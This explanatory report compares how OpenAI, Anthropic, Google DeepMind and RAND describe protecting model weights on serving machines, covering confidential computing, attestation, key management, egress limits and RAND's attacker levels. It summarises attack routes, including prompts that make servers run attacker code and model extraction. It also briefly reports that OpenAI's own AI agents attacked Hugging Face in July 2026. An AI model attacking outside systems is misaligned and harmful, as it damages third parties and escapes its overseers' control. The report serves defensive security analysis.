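# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND describe the security of AI model serving

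## What must be protected when a language model is served?

A large language model is a computer program whose abilities lie almost entirely in its weights, the numbers set during training. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Serving a model means running it on machines that answer users' requests, usually over the internet. Those machines hold the weights in decrypted form while they work, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic (two American AI companies), and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have all published accounts of how to protect such machines. Some of the measures they describe are in operation, while others are under construction or have only been proposed or recommended.

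OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a post that proposes six security measures, describes a model's weights as sequences of numbers stored in one or more files. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of these numbers, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). At one byte per number, the weights would take up between a few hundred gigabytes and a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of portable drives.

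### The path of a request

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines the route a request takes, although the post is mainly about a more secure design that the company was still researching and building. The user's prompt first reaches an API server, which splits the text into tokens, the short fragments of words that the model processes, and runs most of the other logic behind the request. An inference server then runs the model on accelerators, chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs that do the model's arithmetic. The accelerators first process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generate the answer one token at a time. The answer returns to the user through the API server.

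The weights take a shorter route, since the API server never uses them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the inference server moves the weights from host memory (its own main memory) into the accelerators' memory when the service starts, and keeps them there for as long as the service runs. The accelerators read the weights on every pass through the model and never change them. A thief therefore doesn't have to act at a particular moment, because the weights stay in the same place for weeks. A large model may be spread over several accelerators, though, in which case each one holds only part of the weights.

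### Weights at rest, in transit and in use

A model is easiest to protect in storage. A developer can encrypt the file with a standard cipher and keep it in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept a lower level of security there because a thief who takes only the encrypted file can't run the model, though they add that the thief might keep the file until the key leaks or the cipher is broken. The developer can also send the file over a network without decrypting it, since copying it doesn't require the key.

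Weights are hard to protect on an inference server because the server must decrypt them to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that, without special protection, prompts, answers and weights are all unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips. The operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can both read them.

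Homomorphic encryption would in principle remove the need to decrypt, because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and treated full decryption as a requirement. Newer results are much faster but don't overturn that judgement. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds to run a small open model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens using one NVIDIA H100 GPU, against 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, for a model of eight billion weights. Both times cover only the prefill,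 in which the model processes 128 private tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, before any answer appears.

Even a fast version of these systems would leave the weights exposed. In the design of Fan and colleagues, the server holds the weights in plaintext and encrypts only the prompt and what the model computes from it. Encrypting the weights too would require multiplying two encrypted values wherever the model multiplies a weight by a prompt-dependent value. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that this takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted value by a plaintext weight. In a scheme with a single key, anyone who can decrypt the answer can also decrypt the weights, so someone would still have to guard a secret key on a connected machine.

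### Why the weights cannot stay offline

OpenAI explains why model weights are harder to guard than other valuable secrets by comparing them with two that can be kept offline. A root certificate authority, whose signing key underlies the trust that browsers place in websites, can keep that key permanently off the internet, split it so that several people are needed to use it, and post guards around the hardware. The owner of a cryptocurrency fortune can keep the wallet on an isolated device. OpenAI argues that nearly all the benefit of weights comes from using them online. Users must be able to send requests to the machines that hold the weights, and researchers need them on the clusters where they develop new models.

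Some signing keys have to stay online, and security chips can hold these keys and compute the signatures internally. OpenAI notes that such hardware can perform only limited operations. That is enough for a signature, which is a brief calculation with a small secret, but a language model's answer takes repeated passes over its weights, which are an enormous secret, and that work needs accelerators.

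Serving also multiplies the copies of a model, because training tends to happen on a few tightly managed clusters, as Jain and colleagues observe, whereas developers spread inference over rented machines in many data centres, whose owners control the physical hardware. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* says that deployed models are prime targets because they are connected to external networks.

OpenAI's argument shows that the machines must accept requests, but not that the weights ever have to leave them. A typical text prompt and its answer amount to only a few kilobytes. Later in the same post, OpenAI favours network isolation that would let AI systems work apart from the internet, but concedes that this does not suit some uses, such as internet-facing tools. A public service needs some connection, so its operator must decide how narrow that connection can be.

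### The vocabulary of confidential computing

If the weights must be unencrypted somewhere, a developer can at least keep that place small and know exactly what software runs there. Confidential computing is the set of techniques for doing this. It protects data during processing by running the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the core of the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, debugging tools do not work inside the TEE, and the TEE can produce signed proof of the code it runs.

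That proof depends on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. Suppose a program for loading weights contains the line `debug = off` and has a hash beginning `4c91e7`. If an attacker changes the line to `debug = on`, the new hash might begin `b20f3d`. Anyone who knows the approved hash can detect the change without reading the program.

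When a computer starts, it loads its software in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. In measured boot, the machine hashes each layer as it loads and records the hash in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that protects these records from later tampering by software. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the recorded hashes with its own key. The recipient checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved code. An approved program with a security hole will still pass, because these checks identify the software but don't test whether it is secure.

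A key management service (KMS) holds encryption keys and uses or releases them only as its policy allows. Decrypting the weights then requires permission under that policy rather than possession of a key, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic count among the advantages of a KMS. Developers commonly combine a KMS with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts or "wraps" the data key. The wrapped data key can be stored beside the weights because it is unusable until the KMS unwraps it. Only this short key passes through the KMS, not the terabytes of weights, and the KMS can require an attestation before unwrapping the key.

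The table shows what these techniques change for the weights.

| Place | Without a TEE | With TEEs on the processor and the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Encrypted, if the developer chooses | Encrypted |
| Host memory | In the clear | Readable only inside the TEE, or never decrypted there |
| Link from host to accelerator | In the clear | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | In the clear | Encrypted on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, not on the older H100 |
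| Accelerator memory | In the clear | Behind access control; encryption varies or is in dispute |
| Arithmetic units | In the clear | In the clear |

Host memory has two possible entries because there are two ways to deliver the weights. If the accelerator can get the key itself, the host forwards a file it cannot read. Otherwise, a TEE on the host's processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

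The sources disagree about whether accelerator memory is encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell generations controls who may read the memory but leaves the weights there as plaintext, because encrypting every read would slow the hardware too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but states, without having tested one, that the Blackwell B100 encrypts its memory. NVIDIA's release notes describe encrypted traffic between the GPU and its external memory in one Blackwell mode, but this does not establish whether every product encrypts its memory. The disagreement matters most for an attacker with physical probes, since one who breaks in over the network faces the access control in either case.

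Confidential computing adds far less overhead than homomorphic encryption. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a confidential computing company, found that it reduced inference throughput by about 1 to 3 percent on well-configured Blackwell B200 GPUs, and by 30 to 40 percent where the software was poorly suited to it. They tested only speed and assumed the protection worked. Jain and colleagues cite overheads of 10 to 20 percent from other work and report that most inference still runs without confidential computing.

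### Four controls against a theft

Isolation is meant to stop an attacker who has broken into one machine in a developer's cloud from moving to a weight-holding node, meaning any machine on which decrypted weights are present. It can use network barriers, such as OpenAI's proposal that an intruder in one cloud customer's systems should have no way to reach weights in another's. It can also divide a single server. In the design that Anthropic was building in 2025, only a trusted loader, a small program on its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Most of the inference software runs outside the loader and never handles unencrypted weights.

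An attacker who fails to get that far might steal the encrypted file instead and then try to get the key, perhaps by running a modified copy of the serving software that requests the key as the genuine software would. Attested key release prevents this by having the KMS give the key only to a machine whose attestation matches approved code. This protection is also part of the system that Anthropic describes as work in progress.

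Neither control is much use against someone who logs in with valid permission to read the weights. Limiting access reduces the number of employees whose stolen password or bribed cooperation could expose the weights, and two-party control requires a second person to approve the first person's request. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary of OpenAI's own account, reports that the company requires multi-party approval to grant access to unreleased weights. The summary covers research clusters and does not directly address the machines that run ChatGPT.

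A thief must still get the weights out. Egress controls restrict the data that leaves a protected environment, either by permitting traffic only to named addresses or by capping its volume over time. A cap is especially promising for weights because the file is much larger than any answer the server needs to send. Maginative lists restrictions on outgoing traffic among OpenAI's measures for the same research clusters. Anthropic says it may add a further layer to its loader design by limiting bandwidth on servers with decrypted weights.

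A person inside the data centre could skip several of these steps. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which a passive eavesdropper on the link between host and GPU reconstructed a neural network exactly. Encrypting that link would help, but Anthropic said that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and that it would rely on its computing providers for physical security in the meantime.

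### Protecting weights and protecting prompts

The hardware that protects a model's weights can also keep users' prompts and answers private, and companies often present the two aims together. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat them as independent, saying that a system may protect the prompts, the weights or both, and that each needs its own design. One reason is that users and developers distrust different parties. A user may want to hide a prompt from both the cloud provider and the model's developer, while the developer wants to hide the weights from the cloud provider, outside thieves and users.

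User data and model weights also move through the system differently. In Anthropic's account, prompts must be unencrypted at both the API server and the inference server, and the answers must be sent back out. Weights need to be decrypted only at the loader and never have to leave it. A company could therefore decrypt every prompt at its API server, where its own staff might read it, and still protect the weights inside a TEE. The homomorphic system of Fan and colleagues instead hides the prompt from a server that holds the weights unencrypted. A company's promise that nobody can read users' conversations is therefore not evidence that its weights are safe from theft.

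Prompts also endanger the weights, because almost anyone can send one to a public service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads incoming data inside a TEE could let an attacker run programs there and access the decrypted weights.

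## What has each organisation published, and what kind of statement is it?

The four organisations have published policies, design papers, advice and descriptions of their own systems, and the same control can appear in any of them. For example, OpenAI is describing a rule it applies when it writes that its research clusters refuse traffic to unlisted addresses, while RAND recommends a similar restriction that a developer may or may not have adopted.

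A control is "in operation" if the company that runs the machines says it already uses the control, and "in development" if the company says it is building it. A control is "proposed" if the authors describe a design or an aim without committing anyone to build it, and "recommended" if they advise others to adopt it. These labels record what an organisation claims, so even "in operation" does not mean an outsider has checked.

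The word "deployment" can also mislead. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divide safeguards into security measures, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures, which stop people from getting dangerous help from the model. The chapters on deployment therefore cover filters, safety training and the monitoring of use. Any discussion of protecting the serving machines comes under security.

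### Controls that companies say they already run

Anthropic published its report in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of requirements for protecting weights against most attackers. The company says it added more than 100 new security controls. It describes several as implemented, including two-party control over access to weights and a block on unapproved programs on staff devices. Its limits on outgoing data were in operation but "preliminary", and Anthropic expected it would take time to lower them enough to make theft very difficult.

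Anthropic adopted the standard as a precaution, without having determined that Claude Opus 4 needed it. The company reserved the right to switch the measures off if a model proved to be below the relevant capability threshold. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining tasks, so some controls had gaps at the time. The standard comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic moved to version 3 in February 2026, which is another reason the 2025 account may be out of date.

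The ASL-3 report covers serving. Anthropic's list of attack routes includes internet-facing servers and the APIs used to host models, and the company requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. But Anthropic does not explain how the protections on servers that handle customer requests differ from those on clusters used to train new models.

OpenAI's post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) concerns only the supercomputers on which the company trains new models. It is also more specific about the technology, naming Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and explaining how OpenAI's own access-management service handles requests from staff.

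OpenAI hedges the post's summary of weight protections, saying that its measures "may include" the items listed. Elsewhere it states the same rules on approvals and outgoing traffic without qualification, so the phrase looks like cautious drafting rather than doubt about whether the controls existed. OpenAI allows exceptions for research that needs them if other controls compensate, and it deliberately withholds details of how it detects intruders.

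OpenAI called this account a "current snapshot", and it is now more than two years old. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial changes to the research clusters after the company's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI paused some work on the clusters and began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run untrusted code. By 18 August it had added network controls and removed some shared services, but many jobs remained on hold until it could move them to the new arrangements. The changes were mainly meant to contain increasingly capable models rather than prevent weight theft, but they mean that the 2024 post no longer fully describes these clusters.

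OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a more general statement. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two-page security chapter lists encryption, access controls, monitoring and testing as current practice, and OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive.

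OpenAI describes the framework as meeting baseline legal requirements and leaves practices that go further to its separate Preparedness Framework, so the absence of a control from that list is weak evidence that OpenAI lacks it. OpenAI publishes details of risk assessments for individual models in system cards, which it releases when it launches a model. It has also promised to review the governance framework at least once a year and to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, which should make changes easier to date than those to practices described only in a blog post. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such pages, recorded an edit to the framework's web page on 9 September but classed it as a change of presentation only.

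### Designs and proposals

OpenAI had proposed six measures in its post of 3 May 2024:

- trusted computing for accelerators, including confidential computing
- isolation of networks, and of customers who share a cloud
- stronger physical and operational security in data centres
- audits and compliance programmes specific to AI
- the use of AI in cyber defence
- overlapping defences, with continued research into their weaknesses

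These proposals cover both public serving and research. Some of the requirements could be mistaken for descriptions of a finished system. For example, OpenAI writes that unauthorised cloud engineers must not be able to reach model weights, but this is a goal for future infrastructure, not a description of the machines it was renting. OpenAI says the measures will require research and investment, and that the success of confidential computing on GPUs is "far from given".

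One of the six measures was already partly in use, since OpenAI said its models were analysing more security data than human analysts could handle. A month later, in its account of the research clusters, OpenAI still listed the six under research and development on future controls.

Anthropic's post on confidential inference, dated 18 June 2025, is harder to classify. Anthropic says it is working on a system for its own use, built around the trusted loader, which puts the design in development. But it also calls the post "just a sketch of our research" and says it is too soon to forecast which designs or features will result. Near the end, the post uses the present tense to describe how an encrypted request moves through the system, and a hurried reader could mistake this for how Anthropic's model Claude already answers questions.

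The accompanying paper describes something further from a running system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call its central design a sketch or reference design, and they leave open choices that any builder would have to make. For instance, they compare the risks of three places to put the key management service. The paper covers inference but not training, and it leaves out the security of links between accelerators. It mentions backups only to warn that an insecure copy of the weights could defeat the whole scheme.

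*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for confidential serving, criticises their work as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. The description is fair, though only a mild criticism of a paper on design principles. The shorter post is the better source on Anthropic's own servers, because it is the only place where the company says what it is trying to build.

### Policies and recommendations

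Google's framework, now at version 3.1 (17 April 2026), is a policy for deciding how much protection a model needs. Google tests its models against capability levels at which they could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyber attack. The framework recommends how secure the weights should be for a model that reaches one of these levels.

Google may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also do so if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google says it may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose the specific protections, based on the threats at that time.

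This approach leaves room to adapt, but as a result the framework contains very little about machines. In it, Google says it tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks and other methods. Google describes the architecture behind Gemini, its main family of models, only in its wider documents on infrastructure and cloud services.

RAND released *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024 and made small revisions in June. RAND does not run frontier models or a serving system of its own. It interviewed 32 experts and reviewed published evidence to compile the ways an attacker might steal weights. With the experts' help, it estimated how feasible each method would be for five categories of attacker, and it set out benchmark protections for each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

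These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and RAND reports some significant disagreements among them. It also warns that not every expert necessarily supported every recommendation. RAND assumes that developers need to keep their models available online, usually through an API, so its advice applies to production serving, though not only to that setting.

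RAND later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the technical know-how behind a model, and called the extension "descriptive rather than prescriptive". RAND describes what each level of protection involves but does not recommend which level an organisation should reach.

RAND's online playbook is more general. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers practical steps for each phase of an AI system's life, and its authors say that it does not replace compliance frameworks or expert advice. RAND also provides a table of 19 recommended controls for model weights, ranging from role-based permissions to guards and badges. The table covers encryption at rest and in transit, and separation of the systems that process weights. It has no entry for encrypting weights in use or for capping the volume of data that leaves a machine, two of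 the protections that the other documents treat as most promising for serving.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Environment covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, six security measures | 3 May 2024 | Both | Proposed; AI analysis of security data already in use |
| RAND, report on securing weights | May 2024, revised June 2024 | Unspecified; assumes models are available online | Recommended |
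| OpenAI, research infrastructure | 5 June 2024 | Research clusters | In operation at that date |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report | May 2025 | Both, without separating them | In operation at that date; egress limits preliminary |
| Anthropic, confidential inference post | 18 June 2025 | Production serving | In development |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, design paper | June 2025 | Production serving | Proposed |
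| Google, safety framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Unspecified | Policy with recommended security levels |
| OpenAI, governance framework | 28 May 2026 | Unspecified | In operation |
| Hodgson and colleagues, online guide | 2026 | Unspecified | Recommended |
| OpenAI, changes to research environments | 18 August 2026 | Research clusters | Partly in operation, partly in development |

None of these documents both focuses on production serving and describes controls in operation. Anthropic's ASL-3 report comes closest, but it covers the company's systems as a whole. Of the two documents specifically about inference servers, one describes a system under construction and the other a reference design.

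### Research clusters are not production servers

OpenAI's fullest account of its security is therefore of limited use for judging the machines behind ChatGPT. The company says research poses a distinctive problem because the work is varied and changes quickly, and researchers need enough access to be productive. A production server runs a narrower range of programs but takes input from strangers. OpenAI could reasonably make the rules for its servers stricter in some respects and looser in others, so a control on the research clusters is only limited evidence of how it secures those servers.

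The *Frontier Governance Framework* might fill this gap, but its scope is uncertain because OpenAI lists protections for "unreleased" weights without defining the term. It could mean the weights of models that OpenAI has not yet launched, which would exclude the copies that answer ChatGPT users, or weights that it has not published for download, which would include them. The second reading is more likely, because OpenAI says that the framework's risk processes apply to models it has deployed externally. Even then, it is unclear whether every control on the list operates on the inference servers.

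In the security statement for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI warns that some advanced models may present risks that make them unsuitable for certain deployment environments. This is a principle for deciding where to run a model, and it still does not describe the servers.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic directly is risky for the same reason. OpenAI's 2024 post describes controls on a training cluster, while Anthropic's confidential inference design describes plans for an unfinished serving system. Anthropic's design would look more advanced in how it handles decryption keys, and OpenAI's controls would look more real, but readers couldn't tell from this whose production weights are safer. Comparing Anthropic's design with OpenAI's six proposals is fairer, since both concern what future serving systems might do.

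### Shared authors and sources

Several of these documents agree that confidential computing should help to protect the most dangerous models, but the agreement is less impressive because their authorship overlaps. RAND lists six authors for its 2024 report, five from RAND and one, Dan Lahav, from Pattern Labs. Lahav is chief executive of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which wrote the 2025 design paper with Anthropic.

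Irregular says the paper goes beyond the "brief directions" in RAND's report. The paper cites RAND's strong recommendation of confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5, the two highest levels of protection, and uses RAND's requirements when discussing where encryption keys should be kept. Anthropic's post also cites the RAND report. Advice that appears in all of these documents is therefore one recommendation and its later development, rather than several independent recommendations.

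RAND also drew ideas from companies. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and another four had worked at such organisations before. RAND calls the interviews a primary source for its benchmarks and recommendations. A company's controls may therefore resemble RAND's benchmarks because the company followed RAND's advice, or because RAND recorded what people at such companies already thought sensible.

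The companies' policies have common sources too. Google cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as part of the wider discussion that informs its framework, and has used RAND's scale as a reference for the security levels it recommends. OpenAI says its governance framework draws on the idea of responsible scaling policies, which it credits to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Similar thresholds and security levels in these documents may reflect a shared template as much as separate assessments of the risk.

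OpenAI's proposals of May 2024 are the most independent of the group. OpenAI published them in the same month as RAND's final report and did not cite RAND, but both organisations favoured extending confidential computing to accelerators. The proposals are still not fully independent of RAND's work, because RAND had already published an interim report in 2023 and may have interviewed OpenAI staff.

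Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* announces another paper written with RAND and others, informed by more than 20 experts from AI companies, government, academia and the wider industry. A study that excluded everyone who has run frontier models would probably give worse advice. Shared authorship does not make the recommendations wrong, but another endorsement from the same group adds little evidence for them. A published attempt by outsiders to steal weights from a working system would add much more.

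## Which attackers are the protections meant to stop?

A control that stops a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence agency or an engineer with a valid login. A developer's claim to protect model weights therefore means little unless the developer says which attackers the protections are meant to stop. RAND's 2024 report provides a scale for this, which Google uses in its own policy. Anthropic has a separate list of attackers, while OpenAI refers only to broad kinds of adversary.

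### How RAND built its scale

RAND began by listing the ways in which someone might steal weights. It identified 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw that nobody has patched
- using existing credentials, such as a stolen password
- undermining the access control system itself
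- bypassing the main defences, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the server run an attacker's code
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and leaked electronic signals
- physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks on software, equipment or vendors
- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or placing a spy as a job candidate

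RAND included most of these techniques because it found evidence that someone had used them successfully against a real system. It also included some newer techniques that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts said attackers had used in secret. Some of the examples are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for instance, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, though a fix had been available for more than two years.

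The AI-specific category matters most for a public service because some attacks in it require only an ordinary user account. In model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers, and in distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate those answers. Isolating the server stops neither attack, since both use only what the service sends to its customers.

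RAND divided attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, according to their resources and skills. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in weaker categories can. Experts scored how feasible the attacks were for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score represents the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the category would succeed. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, collected their corrections and held workshops to debate the scores. It disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible if real cases showed otherwise.

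Each security level describes the protection that a system needs against the attacker category with the same number. RAND initially matched each measure to the weakest category that scored above 1 on the attack it defends against. For example, if an attack scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, a defence against it would first appear at SL4. RAND found eight attacks that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scoring rule couldn't settle some questions, such as how many independent layers of defence a system needs, so RAND adjusted the lists of measures in further rounds of consultation.

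| Level | Attackers | Examples of the measures that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and indiscriminate mass attacks | Encryption where practical, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a KMS, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
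| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also have everything listed for SL1 and SL2. RAND includes insiders, such as a developer's own staff, in the threat model only from SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

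### What the estimates cannot show

RAND asked its experts to score each attack as if the target were an average technology firm with weak (SL1) protections, plus any specific defence the attack had to overcome. The scores are therefore not estimates of the chance that the same operation would succeed against a developer at SL3 or SL4. RAND also did not derive its lists of measures from trials of attacks on systems built to each level.

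The overall risk of theft can also be large even if the score is modest, because the score applies to one operation and a popular AI company can expect more than one. For illustration, if each of 20 independent operations had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 88 percent.

The experts agreed most about weaker attackers and ordinary digital attacks, and much less about OC4 and OC5, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The only thing most of them agreed on about the AI-specific attacks was that their feasibility was very uncertain. The scale is therefore least reliable at its highest levels, which are the ones the most dangerous models would need.

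RAND gives several reasons why its assessments may understate the threat. Public evidence covers only attacks that were discovered and disclosed, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most of the analysis also assumes that a foreign state is acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to defend against its own government if that government was prepared to use its powers at home.

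RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and serving models is a particular problem at that level. Under SL5, weights stay on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND calls for new hardware that would let models in production meet the standard.

### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques and, with an important exception, Anthropic's own employees.

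Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, through novel attacks or by compromising an insider. Anthropic also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build novel attacks from zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed.

Anthropic excludes these attackers because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because it believes they would fail. This argument is sensible for a state that already has its own weapons programme. It is weaker if that state passes the weights on or loses control of them, because the model could then reach someone it would help a great deal.

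Anthropic's standard requires robust controls against basic insider risk, which comes from an employee who "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". It does not cover sophisticated insider risk, which comes from an employee who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. It also excludes any insider whom a state has compromised.

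The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they distinguish insiders by access, not skill. A brilliant hacker in the finance department is a basic insider, while an unremarkable engineer who can log in to an inference server is a sophisticated one. Read literally, both definitions cover an employee who could request access but has not yet received any. The phrase "can request" would serve no purpose unless it made this employee a sophisticated insider.

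Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop the criminal and terrorist organisations in RAND's OC3 category, but only some of the insiders in that category. The aims of ASL-3 therefore fall between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, even though ASL-3 and SL3 share a number.

These definitions come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and may not match what version 3 requires.

### Google's level for each capability

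The security level that Google recommends depends on which of its "critical capability levels" a model has reached.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | 2+ | The people whom it would help most are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft |
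| Substantially help with high-impact cyber attacks | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation would limit the harm |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (an exploratory category) | 2+ | The harm would develop slowly enough for society to respond |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | 3 | A thief could progress faster to more powerful models |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

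Level 2+, Google's own addition, builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. These "may include" dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, isolated environments for untrusted inputs, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries. Most of the attackers it targets belong to OC3, so Google is addressing some of the SL3 threat without claiming to have reached SL3.

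Google's recommended level reflects both who might attack and how protection would affect innovation. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks, but it recommends level 2+ because it thinks the benefits of stronger protection probably don't justify the harm to innovation. A reader who expects defences against stolen cyber tools to develop slowly would have reason to want a higher level.

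The recommendations are minimums for the whole industry, and Google says its own security may often exceed them. Google adds the condition that the whole frontier AI field must adopt level 4. Google sets no level for its lower "tracked" capabilities and judges case by case whether the existing security for them is adequate.

### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also ties security to capability. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it poses a new kind of threat.

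At the High level, OpenAI requires the same security practices in all three areas, both during development and after release. They include threat models, layered defences, encryption, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. The list appears in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, but it reads as a commitment because OpenAI says it "will require" these practices.

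OpenAI says that its security practices protect against "external and internal adversaries". This could mean a lone hacker and a disgruntled clerk, or an intelligence agency and an engineer it has recruited. A written description of the practices would look much the same in either case, so readers can't tell how strong each practice has to be without knowing which attackers it is meant to stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no security standard for Critical capability, but OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, identified this standard as an important part of the policy that OpenAI had not yet worked out.

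The omission became a practical problem in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold and said the model required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI had continued some work on Astra in the meantime. On 18 August it wrote that some training and evaluation already met its strictest security requirements, which it may have regarded as the missing standard. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

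The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not list attackers either. It sorts cyber and CBRN capabilities into three tiers, and tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. The tiers measure what a model can do, so OpenAI's tier 3 is unrelated to RAND's SL3. The framework's third section, on security, has one list of controls for unreleased weights, and the controls do not get stricter at higher tiers. The list includes multi-party approval, staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity and restrictions on outgoing data, but OpenAI names no class of outside attacker.

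OpenAI therefore has no stated level on RAND's scale. Approval by several people resembles an SL3 measure, but a few matching measures can't establish that a system is at SL3, because RAND expects such a system to have the other SL3 measures and everything at SL1 and SL2.

### When the model is the attacker

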